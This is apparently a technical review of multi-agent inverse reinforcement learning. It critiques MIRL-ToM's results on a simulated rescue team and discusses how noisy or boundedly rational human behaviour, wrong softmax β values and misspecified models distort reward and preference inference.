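Wu and colleagues designed MIRL-ToM (multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning via theory of mind) for teams of strangers. The analyst first reconstructs what each member could have concluded about the other by each moment of the recording, then fits each member's reward weights given those conclusions.

In phase 1, the analyst applies the Bayesian update to each of the medic's recorded actions in turn, using a list of reward profiles, here called *baseline profiles*. This gives an estimate of the explorer's belief about the medic at each step. The estimate for step 3 uses only the first three actions, so the analyst doesn't credit the explorer with knowledge gained later. The analyst then does the same for the medic's belief about the explorer.

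A careful observer with the analyst's list of profiles would have held these beliefs. The real explorer may have considered other possibilities or paid less attention. Wu and colleagues allow each member to have different starting probabilities and a different list, but the analyst has to choose both.

Phase 2 estimates the weights for one member at a time. It uses *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, an established method for single agents. The method summarises a trajectory by its *feature counts*, which record how much of each rewarded item it contains, such as seven searches and three evacuations. If φ(ζ) is the list of feature counts for trajectory ζ and θ is the list of reward weights, then the trajectory's total reward is θ · φ(ζ), each count times its weight, added up. The method assumes that

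P(ζ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · φ(ζ))

so trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature counts in the recordings. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those counts.

To find the best weights, the analyst needs to know how a small change in each one affects the probability of the recordings. The log-probability of a recorded trajectory is θ · φ(ζ) − log Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · φ) over all possible trajectories. Raising the weight for searching increases the first term in proportion to the number of searches in the recording. It increases the second in proportion to the average number of searches that the current weights predict. The slope is the difference between the two, which gives a simple rule for improving the weights:

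θ ← θ + α (φ_recorded − φ_simulated)

Here α is the step size. If the recorded explorer searches seven times per run and the simulated one searches five times, a step size of 0.01 raises the search weight by 0.02. The weights stop changing when the simulated counts match the recorded ones.

For the explorer, the whole of phase 2 goes as follows:

1. Count the explorer's features in the recordings, and start with equal weights for all of them.
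2. Compute the explorer's best response under the current weights, with the medic acting at each step according to the explorer's belief at that step.
3. Simulate a batch of runs with this policy and count the features.
4. Adjust the weights by the rule above and return to step 2.

The analyst repeats this for the medic, with the explorer as the simulated teammate. The two calculations can run at the same time because each uses the beliefs from phase 1, not the other's current weights. The drawback is that these beliefs come from the recording and stay the same in every simulation, so if the simulated medic does something the real one did not, the simulated explorer's belief doesn't change.

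### What it recovered from a simulated team

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the simulated medic and explorer, whose true weights were known, so they could check the recovered weights against them. They recorded 16 runs of 25 steps each, with both agents planning two steps ahead and choosing actions by softmax. In this first test, the agents knew each other's rewards exactly, but the method did not take that into account.

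The baseline profiles were the teammate's true weights ("true"), the same weights with their signs reversed ("opposite"), no goals ("random"), only the weights for the job ("task") and only the weights for social behaviour ("social"). In two of the four conditions, the learner was always certain of one profile, either true or opposite. In the other two, it updated its belief over three profiles, which were true, opposite and random in one condition and random, task and social in the other. The last condition is the most realistic because an analyst studying real people won't have the true profile on the list.

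In Phase 1, when the true profile was available, it was clearly distinguishable from the random one, and the opposite profile ended with a very low probability. When the true profile was unavailable, the medic's behaviour looked mainly task-oriented, while the explorer's fitted the task and social profiles about equally well.

The table compares the true weights with those from phase 2. It leaves out the condition with a fixed opposite belief, which never produced stable weights.

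| Item | True weight | Fixed true belief | Belief over true, opposite, random | Belief over random, task, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treat | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: distance to a found victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Medic: call | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
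| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: distance to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The table doesn't really support the abstract's claim that MIRL-ToM can recover the agents' rewards. The medic's true weight for evacuating is more than three times its weight for treating victims, yet the recovered weights are about equal. Its true weight for waiting is close to zero, but the recovered weight is nearly as large as the one for evacuating. This is probably because the medic often has nothing to do until the explorer arrives. In new simulations with the true weights, it waited for about 9 of the 25 steps, and a reward for waiting is an easy way to reproduce that behaviour.

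The error would matter in a new situation, such as one where a ready victim and a willing explorer are two moves away. If we count only the rewards for waiting and evacuating, and discount later rewards by 0.9 per step, then under the medic's true weights waiting three steps is worth 0.081 and going to evacuate the victim is worth 0.510. Under the weights in the last column, waiting is worth 0.705 and evacuating 0.227, so a trainer who relied on them would predict that the medic stays put.

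Wu and colleagues also describe the weights from the two updating conditions as very close to those from the condition with a fixed true belief. This is true for the medic, whose weights differ by at most 0.06, but not for the explorer, whose weight for distance to a caller is 0.01 in one condition, 0.62 in another and 0.26 in the third. Answering a call and evacuating a victim probably occur together so often that many ways of dividing the reward between them fit the same recordings.

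Comparing behaviour is a more forgiving test than comparing rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that it is also a better one, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Their first measure adds up the differences in average feature counts per run. The second, policy divergence, compares the probabilities of each action at each step and is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Agent's weights | Count difference, medic | Count difference, explorer | Policy divergence, medic | Policy divergence, explorer |
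|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, simulated again | 2.38 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed true belief | 4.52 | 3.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Belief over true, opposite, random | 7.53 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Belief over random, task, social | 4.50 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Opposite goals | 30.55 | 14.84 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The recovered agents' feature counts are far closer to the recordings than those of agents with opposite goals. But the method adjusts the weights to match those counts, so a good score is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Policy divergence, which compares action probabilities, is a more independent test. The recovered explorer does well on it, but the recovered medic's action probabilities are still about half as far from the truth as those of a medic with opposite goals. Wu and colleagues point out that this measure also depends on the overall size of the weights, so part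 of the medic's gap may arise because the recovered medic chooses more or less decisively than the real one.

The top row shows how much chance affects the counts. Agents with the true weights still differed from the recordings by more than 2, so the explorer's score of 1.26 can't mean that its weights were better than the true ones. The score also doesn't show that leaving the true profile off the list helps. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the difference in scores was statistically significant.

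### When the agents really were strangers

In the first test, the agents had nothing to learn about each other, which is odd for a method about first encounters. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded a second set of runs, in which each agent started with equal probabilities for the other's true, opposite and random profiles and updated them as it worked.

The count differences were 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer, close to the variation from chance in the first test. The recorded medic called 5.88 times per run, and the recovered medic called 5.25 times. The largest difference was in the explorer's searches, with 8.25 recorded and 6.50 recovered. The method can therefore reproduce the average behaviour of agents who are learning about each other, but it remains unknown whether it can recover their rewards. Wu and colleagues report no weights for this test, and the weights in the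 first test were often wrong even when the counts matched.

It is also unclear how much the updating contributes, because none of the conditions uses a fixed belief that gives every profile the same probability throughout. A fixed true belief is an ideal that no analyst of real people could have, and a fixed opposite belief is the worst possible guess. The results show that a terrible model of the teammate ruins the estimate, but a vague model that never improves might do almost as well as one that is updated.

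The simulation is also easier than real teamwork because the agents' rewards stay the same throughout and only their beliefs about each other change. If the explorer had stopped caring about searching halfway through, phase 2 would still have fitted a single set of weights to the whole recording.

### How much depends on the list of profiles

Wu and colleagues call the choice of baseline profiles paramount, and the condition with opposite goals shows why. An evacuation takes two people, and a teammate with opposite goals avoids evacuations. The simulated medic can therefore hardly ever complete one, however much weight it places on them, while the recordings contain almost three per run. The update keeps adjusting the weights to close this gap, but no adjustment can, so the weights swing back and forth or drift. Where the learning curves seem to settle, they do so only because the step size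 shrinks over the 30 rounds of fitting. In the other conditions, the weights settled after about 15 rounds.

This failure is at least visible. An unsuitable list that still allowed the weights to settle would be harder to notice, because the error would distort the fitted weights. For example, if the list made the medic seem less willing to evacuate than it was, explaining the explorer's recorded evacuations might require an exaggerated evacuation weight.

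Wu and colleagues suggest adding the fitted reward functions to the list of candidates and repeating both phases until nothing changes. They did not test this. Repeating the phases would help if the first estimates were reasonably close, but a bad first estimate would become a candidate in the second round and could reinforce itself.

Designing teammates by hand causes a similar problem for agents that work in a team themselves. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes agents that predict their teammates' behaviour with a trained network and then plan for the whole team. The training data came from seven hand-designed profiles that had learned to work together in pairs. The paper concludes that coping with unknown teammates would require more varied training, including randomly formed teams and cases with no record of past behaviour.

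### Estimating what each member thought of the others

Later work seems to have cited MIRL-ToM more often than built on it, and the equilibrium assumption is still common. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) produces a probability distribution over everyone's objectives, an improvement on methods that give a single best guess, and does so fast enough to use while the agents are still moving. But its system has a built-in Nash equilibrium solver.

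Khan and colleagues come closest to the problem that MIRL-ToM addresses. For each driver, their analyst estimates what the driver wants and what the driver thinks the other one wants. Each driver works out an equilibrium of the game as they imagine it, then carries out their own part. When two drivers imagine different games, their actions may not fit together, which is how the two cars got stuck. The analyst doesn't have to choose a list of profiles, because the estimates can take any value in a continuous range. But the analyst has to estimate more objectives, four instead of two with two drivers and 25 instead of five with five.

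They proved that the problem can have several local optima, even in very simple games, and this happened in their simulated lane change. While the cars were stuck, the method estimated that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road, which explained the standstill but was wrong. Once the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly identified what its driver wrongly believed about the first. It never fully recovered the first driver's false belief about the second, because by then the cars had separated and that belief no longer affected how the first driver drove. An analyst can learn about a false belief only while it affects behaviour, and the same should apply to a medic and an explorer at opposite ends of a building.

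The method treats each driver's view of the other as fixed within a short time window, then moves the window forward. MIRL-ToM explicitly models how a member's view should change with each action, but works only with the profiles on its list. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) models the learning process itself, for two agents that must infer each other's objectives at the same time.

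### Separating a member's own wishes from concern for a partner

Even an analyst who knows what each member expected can misread why a member helped. On its own weights, the explorer prefers searching two rooms (0.453) to helping the medic evacuate a victim (0.405). If it also counts the medic's reward at a fifth of its own, helping is worth 0.81 × (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.63), or 0.507, so it helps. An explorer that gave no weight to the medic's reward but had an evacuation weight of 0.63 would value helping at 0.510 and do the same.

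Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to tell such people apart. They write an agent's reward as its own *intrinsic* reward plus a share of everyone else's:

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of the other members' intrinsic rewards)

The number λ_i is the agent's level of altruism. At 0 the agent gives no weight to the others' rewards, at 1 it values their average reward as much as its own, and below 0 it wants them to do badly.

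The solution is to watch the same agent with different partners. Suppose each explorer is paired with someone who will take part in an evacuation but gets no reward from it. Helping is now worth only 0.405 to the altruistic explorer, so it searches, while the other explorer still gets 0.510 from helping and still helps.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this for agents that choose by softmax and are in equilibrium. With only one group, the analyst can determine intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, even if they already know how altruistic everyone is. With two sufficiently different groups for each agent, the analyst can determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Adding one person to the team is enough to make these groups. For a team of two, the analyst adds a third member and records all three pairs. The partners must behave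 differently across groups, so replacing one with someone who acts the same way doesn't help. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is hard to check in practice whether the groups differ enough.

The proof assumes that the analyst knows the agents' policies exactly. For real recordings, the paper offers a two-stage Bayesian method, which first infers which policies could have produced the recordings and then favours rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. The best version measures how far each agent's policy is from a softmax response to the others' policies, so the agents only have to be close to equilibrium.

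They tested it on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, using 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The error in the estimated altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, was 0.024 when the recordings covered four different groups and 0.352 when they all came from one. A more direct Bayesian method, which does assume equilibrium, had an error of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, so varied groups don't always make a large difference. In games with four players, however, the direct method became less accurate with more data, probably because equilibria became harder to fit.

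The second test was a kitchen based on *Overcooked*, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and were all selfish or slightly spiteful. One got its reward from delivering food, one from cooking and one from both. The two-stage method's altruism error was 0.008 with recordings of all three pairs and 0.076 with the same number of recordings of just one pair.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one that knew the true rewards, although nobody in the recordings had been altruistic. With rewards from an existing method that learned from one pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to get the chef something they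 didn't want. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the existing one could not learn from more than one pair.

This approach's limitation is the opposite of MIRL-ToM's. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents already know each other's intrinsic rewards, because otherwise their behaviour would change as they got to know each other. They leave learning agents to future work. Their method also requires each agent to be equally altruistic towards everyone, which rules out a medic who is generous only to friends. Still, varying the partners should help with first encounters too. In the rescue simulation, recordings of the explorer with a partner who often calls but rarely has a victim ready would separate the reward for answering calls from the reward for evacuating.

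### Recordings of real people

Wu and colleagues describe human data as the natural next step, but there appears to be no published test of MIRL-ToM on people. The closest work is *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, which also infers both what agents value and what they expect of each other. Its method recovered the true values and expectations in a simulated foraging task. For people cooperating in a hallway task, the inferred maps of their goals changed as they became more skilled. If that change is real, a single set of weights for a whole recording will be too simple for people who are learning a task. In monkeys that were not cooperating, the animals' inferred predictions of each other's behaviour correlated with social rank.

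*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) applies related methods to pedestrians in public spaces. Suitable recordings of rescue teams also exist. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) uses missions in the video game Minecraft where teams of three search a collapsed office building, though it infers mistaken beliefs rather than rewards.

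The main obstacle with people is that nobody knows their true weights, so there is nothing to compare the estimates with. An experimenter could reduce the problem by paying participants different amounts for searching and evacuating, then checking whether the method recovers the difference. The experimenter could also fit the weights on one team and use them to predict what the same person does with a new partner. That would be a harder test than any in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, where agents given the recovered weights only had to reproduce the behaviour used to estimate them.

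## How noisy human behaviour limits what can be inferred

The softmax rule treats every departure from the best action as the same kind of randomness, with the amount controlled by one number, β. But people depart from the best action for several reasons, and an observer who attributes every departure to randomness can become very confident in the wrong profile.

### Four explanations for an odd choice

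Suppose two people are making soup together, and one of them, who prefers onions, takes a tomato. This choice may be a random slip, such as reaching into the wrong box. It may come from limited planning, if the cook didn't foresee that the tomato would mean waiting for a chopping board. It may reflect a systematic bias, such as always overestimating how long onions take to chop. Or the cook may have a reason that the observer hasn't modelled, such as a colleague standing in front of the onions.

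Random slips average out. Over several hundred choices, a cook who wants onions but sometimes grabs the wrong box will still take more onions than tomatoes, and the observer can estimate from the proportion how often the cook slips. The effects of limited planning, biases and unmodelled reasons don't average out, because they push the cook the same way whenever the same situation comes up. More observations then make the observer more confident that the cook prefers tomatoes, even though the cook doesn't, just as Janice's dislike of climbing looked like a preference for tea.

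The softmax rule describes someone who knows exactly what each option is worth but chooses a little carelessly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent could follow the rule perfectly only by estimating the value of every action perfectly. The rule therefore doesn't describe the mistakes people make when they haven't thought far enough ahead.

### A weak preference or a careless cook

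Even when slips are the only problem, they hide how strongly the cook prefers one ingredient to the other. Suppose the cook picks onions over tomatoes 73% of the time when both are equally easy to reach. Under the softmax rule, the odds of choosing an onion are exp(β × gap), where gap is the difference in reward. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7, or roughly e, so β × gap is about 1. A cook with β = 1 and a gap of 1 fits the data, but so does a more careless cook with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. Watching more choices between onions and tomatoes can't show which description is correct.

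Often this makes no difference to a helper. Both versions of the cook have a 73% chance of taking an onion next time, and both would rather be given an onion. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer with unlimited data who assumes softmax choice with the wrong β still ranks all possible policies correctly.

The difference matters when the helper has to weigh the cook's preference against something else. Suppose the helper can hand over an onion every time, but the team loses 0.4 each time. Without help, the cook ends up with a tomato 27% of the time. If the gap is 1, the average loss from those tomatoes is 0.27 per choice, so helping isn't worth it. If the gap is 2, the average loss is 0.54, so helping is worth it. A helper who has to choose between two cooks' wishes faces the same problem, because the cook who makes more mistakes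 will seem to have the weaker preference.

The solution is to observe a choice in which the rewards are known. Suppose the cook also chooses between two identical onions, one of which earns a bonus of 1 point. Taking the bonus 73% of the time implies β = 1, and taking it 62% of the time implies β = 0.5. The helper can then work out the difference in reward between onions and tomatoes, provided the cook is equally careful in both kinds of choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about beliefs. If an analyst knows that a server in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the analyst can use the server's choices to estimate what the server believes.

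### What a wrong β costs

Suppose the helper considers only two profiles, with gaps of +1 and −1 in favour of onions. The likelihood of an onion is e^β / (1 + e^β) under the first profile and 1 / (1 + e^β) under the second, so each choice multiplies the odds of the profile it favours by e^β. That factor is about 2.7 if β = 1 and about 148 if the helper assumes β = 5.

Now suppose the cook prefers onions, with β = 1, and the helper is already 95% sure of this. Then the cook takes a tomato. A helper who assumes β = 1 drops to 87%, which is reasonable. A helper who assumes β = 5 drops to 11%, so one slip overturns a correct belief. The drop is this large because the helper expects the cook to slip in fewer than one choice in a hundred, when the cook actually slips in more than a quarter of them.

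With these two profiles the damage is temporary. If the helper starts from equal probabilities, its odds depend on how many more onions than tomatoes the cook has taken. In the long run the cook will take more onions, so the helper will favour the onion profile whatever β it assumes. But a helper often has to act early. After three choices, there is an 18% chance that the cook has taken more tomatoes than onions. A helper with β = 5 would then be at least 99% sure of the wrong profile, while one with β = 1 might be only 73% sure.

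Adding a third profile can make the error permanent. Suppose the helper also considers a cook who has no preference and picks each vegetable half the time. A helper with β = 5 expects a cook who prefers onions to take them 99.3% of the time. The actual rate of 73% fits indifference much better than it fits this prediction. On average, each choice nearly doubles the odds of indifference relative to the onion profile, so with enough evidence the helper becomes certain that the cook has no preference.

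The theorem that a wrong β preserves the ranking applies only if some candidate reward function can reproduce the observed behaviour. With β = 5, that function would need a reward gap of 0.2, which isn't on the helper's list, so the theorem doesn't apply. A method that uses a fixed list of profiles is therefore more vulnerable to a wrong β than one that can adjust the size of the rewards.

Assuming too low a β has milder effects. If the cook's true β is 5 and the helper assumes 1, the helper needs to see three onions in a row to become 95% sure, even though a single onion would justify being more than 99% sure.

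*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared how much irrational behaviour harms inference with how much modelling it wrongly does. When the simulated robot had a correct model of the person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes hindered its inferences and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming softmax choice with β = 10 mattered far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because the other one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

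### Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who tries to learn a person's biases and preferences together can't settle the ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann start by splitting behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, but they generously assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.

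Every reward function is compatible with that knowledge, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. The observer therefore needs some reason to prefer one pair to another. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

Unfortunately, some absurd combinations are about as simple as possible:

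- The cook wants nothing and mechanically carries out the observed behaviour.
- The cook wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The cook hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each requires a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible combination also has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

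Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so does the reversed reward function with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. Reversing both takes very little extra code. In the onion example, a cook with a gap of −1 and β = −1 prefers tomatoes but tends to choose what they like less, and the product of the gap and β is still 1.

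Finally, a sensible combination is probably much longer than the absurd ones. It has to include, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures and between people, and can change when someone hears an opposing argument.

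This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They prove the earlier steps, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Those steps are enough to show that the observer can't tell from simplicity alone whether the cook likes onions or hates them.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to this problem by adding *normative assumptions*, which are claims about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation. One example is requiring β to be positive, which rules out the cook who chooses what they like less. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A helper that uses a softmax rule and a short list of profiles has already made very strong ones. The argument therefore leaves room for goal inference, but it shows that some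 of the helper's conclusions come from its assumptions rather than from the cook's behaviour.

An observer can also watch the person in several tasks. This helps with some ambiguities in reward functions, but a cook with reversed preferences and a reversed planner would act just like an ordinary cook in every kitchen. New environments help once the observer has narrowed down the possible planners. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from a model of how people plan and looks for environments where their behaviour should reveal the most about the model's unknown parameters.

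Another option is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using demonstrations from similar tasks and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known or someone can label them, then training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The labels provide the normative assumptions. This approach should work well if people make similar mistakes in the new task, and poorly otherwise.

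### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate reach a rather different answer from Hong and colleagues.

Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how people can depart from each common model of human choice without invalidating an observer's inferences. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if the person deviates from it. An observer who assumes softmax choice will still identify the best policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. But the observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the person follows the softmax rule, with any β. Neither guarantee covers a cook who usually takes the worse vegetable because they badly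 overestimate chopping times.

The observer also has to know how much the person discounts later rewards. A small error in the discount can cause a large error in the inferred reward function, although the 2022 paper suggested that the resulting error would presumably be small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated. The same holds for small errors about where actions lead.

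Potential shaping explains how this can happen. Suppose the explorer discounts by 0.91 per step and the analyst assumes 0.90. The analyst can add a bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it, because the two cancel at a discount of 0.90. At 0.91 they leave a net penalty of 1 for each step that ends in the room, which is twice the explorer's reward for an evacuation. The analyst's reward function fits the recordings perfectly, but a robot that used it with the correct discount would stay out of that room.

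Skalse and Abate also showed that small changes in the observed behaviour can mislead the observer. A cook who takes onions 50.1% of the time and one who takes them 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences but are almost impossible to tell apart. Confusing them does little harm because neither has a strong preference, but Skalse and Abate's distance measure doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so it treats the confusion as a total failure.

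Hong and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, a person doing a task with continuous actions can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward estimate. But to construct such a person, they had to distort the probabilities of just the actions that happened to be in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

They then proved a more hopeful result. If θ* is the true list of reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred one and D the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, then

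E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

so halving the model's error halves the limit on the expected squared error in the reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems violate it.

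Their experiments fitted the hopeful view, as the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model of the person. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer journey past lava to a more valuable goal, and moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. The result was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

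Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually moved the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred where the player wanted to land. This result is encouraging because the biases came from real people, but the observer had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad.

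The two groups disagree most clearly about the discount. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in it has a limited effect, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that the effect can be enormous. The results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the room with the huge bonus and charge. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

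For a helper with a short list of plausible profiles, Hong and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth, because nobody would put that room on the list. Their guarantee is still weak in practice. For the explorer, with six actions and rewards of at most 0.5, mistaking a discount of 0.91 for 0.90 gives an upper limit of about 6.7 on the divergence D, which would allow the explorer's typical action to be several hundred times less likely under the model than in reality. The evidence that moderate errors do moderate harm therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

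*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent result that is also encouraging. If a person behaves in every environment like someone with a slightly wrong reward function, the reward function learned from them works about as well in new environments as the person does. This applies to someone with a slightly mistaken idea of the task or an unexpected β, but not to someone whose mistakes look like different preferences in different environments, as happens when a person plans only a few steps ahead.

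### Modelling people who plan only part of the way

To account for limited planning, the observer can replace the softmax rule with a model of how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans for a while, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. Each time, the person examines a random number of future states, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. With the settings used in the experiments, the average is 38 states, in puzzles with around 100,000. The search is also slightly random, so the person may overlook a good route.

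The observer runs this model forwards under many hypotheses at once, each with a goal and a partial plan. When a hypothetical plan runs out, or no longer matches what the person has done, the observer extends it with another limited search. The observer gives more weight to hypotheses whose plans predict the person's movements, and its belief in each goal is the total weight of the hypotheses with that goal. The observer plans only as far ahead as the modelled person does, so it doesn't need to solve the whole task for every possible goal.

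The advantage is clearest when someone makes an irreversible mistake. In one maze, each key can open only one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses their first key on the nearest door towards it, without realising that they need two other keys to reach it. The model treats this as a failed attempt to reach the blue gem, and its estimate settles on that goal when the player opens the door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with observers that assume softmax choice. The ordinary softmax observer failed mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations in three of the four tasks, so its failure is weak evidence against its model of people. A second version had an unfair advantage because it received the full recordings beforehand and could concentrate its calculations on the states in them. The table shows the results three quarters of the way through each recording.

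| Task | Possible goals | True goal ranked first, limited planner | True goal ranked first, softmax with advantage | Probability of true goal, limited planner | Probability of true goal, softmax with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

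The softmax observer with the advantage picked the right goal more often in every task, although it was less confident in three of them. Its noise setting was fixed, so a better choice of β might have made it more confident. Some of the recordings also came from the limited-planning model itself, which favours the new method. The experiment therefore shows that modelling limited planning makes inference practical in large tasks, but not that it identifies goals more accurately than a softmax rule with enough computation.

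The evidence from people is more favourable. Eight participants judged the goals in ten maze recordings, six of which showed poor or failed plans. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the limited-planning model and 0.51 with those of the softmax observer. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people quickly changed their minds about the goal. The softmax observer's estimate did not change quickly, because the model assigns a fairly high probability to undoing an earlier move through noise. In a separate test on 30 recordings from each of five people, the limited-planning model ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block task.

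*Rational Inverse Reasoning* models errors in choosing a strategy separately from errors in carrying it out, using a softmax rule for each. This distinguishes a clumsy cook with a good plan from a skilled cook with a bad one.

### Estimating β during the task

The simplest remedy for slips is to infer β together with the profile instead of assuming its value. The helper keeps a probability for each combination of β and profile and updates these probabilities in the usual way.

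Suppose the helper thinks the cook prefers either onions or tomatoes by 1, and that β is either 1 or 5. The helper gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 0.25. The cook then takes three onions, followed by a tomato.

| Combination | After three onions | After the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers onions, β = 5 | 0.705 | 0.052 |
| Prefers onions, β = 1 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| Prefers tomatoes, β = 1 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
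| Prefers tomatoes, β = 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After three onions, the helper thinks the cook is probably very reliable. After the tomato, the helper no longer thinks so, but the inferred preference falls only from 99% to 89%. The helper can separate β from the gap here only because both profiles have a gap of 1. If the gaps in the listed profiles are too large, the estimate of β will be too low.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) belongs to a line of work on robots that move among people, in which a robot becomes less confident in its predictions when a pedestrian does something it had assigned a low probability. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation.

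A robot can also estimate how many levels of strategic reasoning a person is using, a quantity close to the order of theory of mind. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), a robot that shares control of a machine with a person keeps a probability distribution over these levels. It then chooses the action that does best against the whole distribution rather than only the most likely level.

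A single β may also be too crude for someone who is reliable only in some situations. For AI systems trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one comparison to the next, so that choices a known bias has probably influenced count for less. A helper could do the same for a cook who is careless only when rushed, but it would first have to know that rushing causes the carelessness.

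### Noticing that no profile fits

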